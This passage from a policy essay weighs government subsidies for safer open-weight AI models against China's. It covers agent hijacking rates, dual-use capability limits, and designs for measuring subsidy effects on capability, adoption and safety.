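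A safer model protects ordinary users only if they switch to it. In an invented example, existing open models let attackers hijack 6 per cent of agents' tasks, and a subsidised one lets them hijack 1 per cent. If the subsidised model's share of use rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the average failure rate falls from 5.5 to 4 per cent. The gain also depends on which model it replaces. The Manhattan Institute writes that independent tests found Chinese models far easier to hijack than American ones, but CAISI's public attacks all failed against GLM-5.2. Replacing GLM-5.2 would help much less than replacing DeepSeek's 2025 models.

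The safer model does not stop someone planning an attack, because they can keep using the old one. If the new model is also better at hacking or biology than anything already public, the subsidy has helped the attacker. Rivals can also learn from published weights. Luong reports that Meta turned away from open releases in 2025 partly because Chinese developers had used Llama's architecture to advance their own models. A subsidy meant to compete with China could therefore also speed up Chinese developers.

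Muse Spark shows how hard the balance is. Before Meta added protections, the original closed model crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. According to Consensus Drift, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was unsuitable for open release "in its current form". Meta has since published an open version. How well its protections last will depend on whether Meta removed the dangerous knowledge or only trained the model to refuse.

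The Manhattan Institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. A government could aim for that range by funding models that match Chinese ones in ordinary work, such as customer support and programming. Testers would also have to find them no more capable in biology or cyberattack than the best open model already available. Limiting capability is easier in biology, where a developer can leave specialised material out of the training data. It is harder to subsidise coding models without helping attackers, because a model that is good at finding faults in software is useful to them as well as to programmers.

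### Data for a fair test

Better records could turn some of these arguments into measurements. If Chinese provinces introduced their discounts at different times, a researcher could compare companies that received them with similar companies that did not:

effect = change in supported companies − change in unsupported companies

If supported companies gained 90 points on a capability scale over a year and the others gained 70, the estimated effect of the support would be 20 points. The subtraction removes influences that affect both groups, such as a new American chip rule. But open release would make the subsidy look less effective than it was, because unsupported companies can download a supported company's model and learn from it, which raises their own scores.

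Grants of computing time would allow a cleaner comparison. If officials score applications and fund everyone above a cut-off, the projects just above and just below it should be of similar quality. Researchers could follow both groups and measure their models' ability, adoption and resistance to misuse. European computing programmes and any American open-weight initiative could publish the scores of both funded and rejected applicants so that outsiders can make this comparison.

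Adoption data would have to come from the companies that run models. Cloud providers could publish how much text each model processes, in totals that don't identify customers, and a survey of randomly chosen companies could cover private servers. The House Homeland Security Committee lists some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running", so Congress might support some of this. The survey would need to include other models as well as Chinese ones, because the effect of a subsidy depends on what people were using before.

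To measure how subsidies affect safety, testers in all three regions would need to examine subsidised and unsubsidised models in the same way, with refusals removed, as soon as each model is released. They would also need to record the best open model available on that date. Otherwise a government could spend heavily on a safer model without learning whether it had replaced a more dangerous one or only become another option.
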